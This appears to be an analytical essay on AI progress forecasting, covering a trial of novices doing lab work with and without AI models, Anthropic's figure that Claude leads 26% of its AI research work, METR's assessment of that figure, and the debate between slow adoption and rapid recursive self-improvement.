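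| Median forecast | Web only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much the models would help.

The virologists were furthest from the result, mostly because they overestimated beginners. They expected 30% of novices to finish with only the web, more than four times the actual share. The gap between their two medians was ten percentage points, compared with 15 for the whole sample. People who do laboratory work every day may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. The virologists' larger error could also be chance, since there were only 17 of them. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, the three groups kept the same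 order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

METR considers the baseline success rate for novices one of the trial's main benefits, because specialists had disagreed about how much novices could do without AI. If a later trial finds that 20% of novices succeed with a model, forecasters will know to compare that with a baseline of about 7%, not 30%.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

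A small reduction was reasonable. If models doubled the novices' odds of finishing, the trial would have missed the effect 64% of the time. If models made no difference, the trial would have found no significant effect about 95% of the time. Finding no significant effect should therefore multiply the odds of a doubling, relative to no difference, by 64 ÷ 95, or 0.67, which is a cut of only a third. A tripling became much less plausible, because the trial would probably have detected it. This calculation uses only whether the result was significant, not the exact counts, which were a little worse for the models.

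Forecasters also said how hypothetical results would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the estimate, presumably because an outbreak also depends on who would try to cause one and what else they would need. Recording these forecasts beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

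They didn't expect that result soon, though. Their median forecast for novices with models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one participant in a group of 77. The forecasts are so close together that people seem to have copied the last result rather than predicted the next one. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models give better laboratory advice, so a result well above 7% wouldn't be very surprising.

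### Anthropic's 26%

Outsiders can't repeat the work inside an AI company, so they have to decide how much to trust the company's own measurements. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the figure was 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran fully autonomously.

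The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, in which Ho proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET is the US government's catalogue of the tasks that make up each occupation. Anthropic had its own models rate how much of the work Claude led. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants to give the public and governments a better view of the extent to which AI is building its own successors.

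The percentage of projects that Claude leads can rise in two ways. Suppose staff lead 100 projects. If Claude takes over 26 of them, it leads 26% of the total. If staff keep all 100 and Claude leads 35 extra projects that nobody had time for, it also leads 26% (35 ÷ 135), but staff have handed nothing over. A forecaster would also want to know whether those 35 projects were important or just cheap to run.

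Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that AI development was so fast that it needed to slow down. A generous rating would have helped both the share sale and his argument, so the announcement alone should change a forecast only modestly. But Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measurements, which makes publishing a badly inflated figure risky.

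The best outside evidence so far comes from METR, whose researchers studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speed-up. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

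A non-expert's success makes it more believable that Claude does a large share of the work, but it doesn't confirm that Claude leads 26% of it. If 26% of a fixed job took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, Claude would also have to speed up much of the work it didn't lead, or let the company do more in parallel. Both are plausible, since Claude collaborated on nearly everything.

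Readers of METR's findings also have to trust METR. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR has questioned Anthropic's evidence before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

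Even an accurate measure of staff productivity would be hard to turn into a forecast. Anthropic claimed that doubling overall progress would take about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the gain it had seen. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Redwood guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. With estimates that far apart, the same productivity figure could mean that a doubling is close or years away.

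Tests of AI research that outsiders can run give more mixed results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human-authored paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning research projects. Neither result contradicts the 26%, because a model can lead many ordinary projects under supervision and still be poor at inventing a new method. In TasteVal, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts but invented little.

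According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, public information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary company releases. The simplest way to improve this estimate would be to have outside researchers rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings. If Claude rated itself as leading 26% of the sample and the outsiders said 10%, we would know roughly how much to discount the published figure. A better test would randomly assign similar projects to teams with full access to Claude and teams with much less, then compare how long they took. This would directly measure how much time Claude saves, though Anthropic would have to slow down some of its own work.

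Confirming the 26% figure wouldn't show that non-experts could get the same help from Claude. The people supervising it included some of the world's best-trained AI researchers, and they had access to internal models and far more computing power than a customer can buy.

### Normal technology or a few more years?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They separate what a model can do from the products people build with it, and both from the much slower process of organisations changing how they work. Cotra and Narayanan discuss one cause of delay in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers of an AI agent that books travel or drives a car can't fix its mistakes until it has made them in real conditions. That takes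 time, and people may not want to be affected by those mistakes.

On this view, non-experts should get expert-level answers long before they regularly complete expert-level projects. Rosie's vaccine fits this view, because a chatbot that was much better at biology would not have removed the 120 hours of paperwork or the need for a laboratory.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026), who hosts a technology podcast, expects much faster progress. Patel thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. These automated researchers would then speed up AI development so much that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

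Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about three years. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can come up with profound new questions, but replies that it solved the Millennium problem without that ability. AI companies also need new questions less than mathematicians do, because they mostly want to know which changes make a model better, and they can test a change by training a model with it. Patel thinks much of the progress in AI has come from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and that current models are already very good at both.

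This argument supports a forecast about AI research more strongly than one about other fields. A company can evaluate a new training method on a computer, but testing a new treatment takes patients and time. Patel's forecast for all fields therefore depends on faster AI research producing models that can make up for slow experiments or need fewer of them.

Patel's argument implies that a user's training will soon stop mattering wherever a computer can check the answer. But non-experts might not gain much, because a company that can run thousands of automated researchers doesn't need an amateur to pick a problem. Faster progress would also mean that each delay before release leaves the public further behind. If models improve twice as fast, keeping one internal for six months leaves customers as far behind as a year's delay would have before.

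People who take rapid progress seriously also disagree about how likely it is. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. By Bayes' rule, evidence that is four times as likely if this happens as if it doesn't would raise a 20% estimate to 50%.

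Ordinary offices may not provide evidence that helps choose between the two forecasts. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that this kind of progress is "not what I am seeing at all". Patel has long argued that current models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn. A slow year for AI in offices is therefore likely under either forecast and should change neither much.

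Amateur proofs don't distinguish the two views well either. Narayanan and Kapoor have little reason to expect a long delay in mathematics, where an amateur needs only a subscription and perhaps Lean, and a wrong proof doesn't hurt a patient. Repeating the biology trial would be more useful, but it would still take place in a laboratory someone else had equipped. If novices did much better in the trial but almost nobody outside it completed such projects, that would fit slow adoption. If untrained people were regularly getting personalised vaccines for their dogs made and approved by 2028, without a university team behind each one, that would be much harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain than for Patel.
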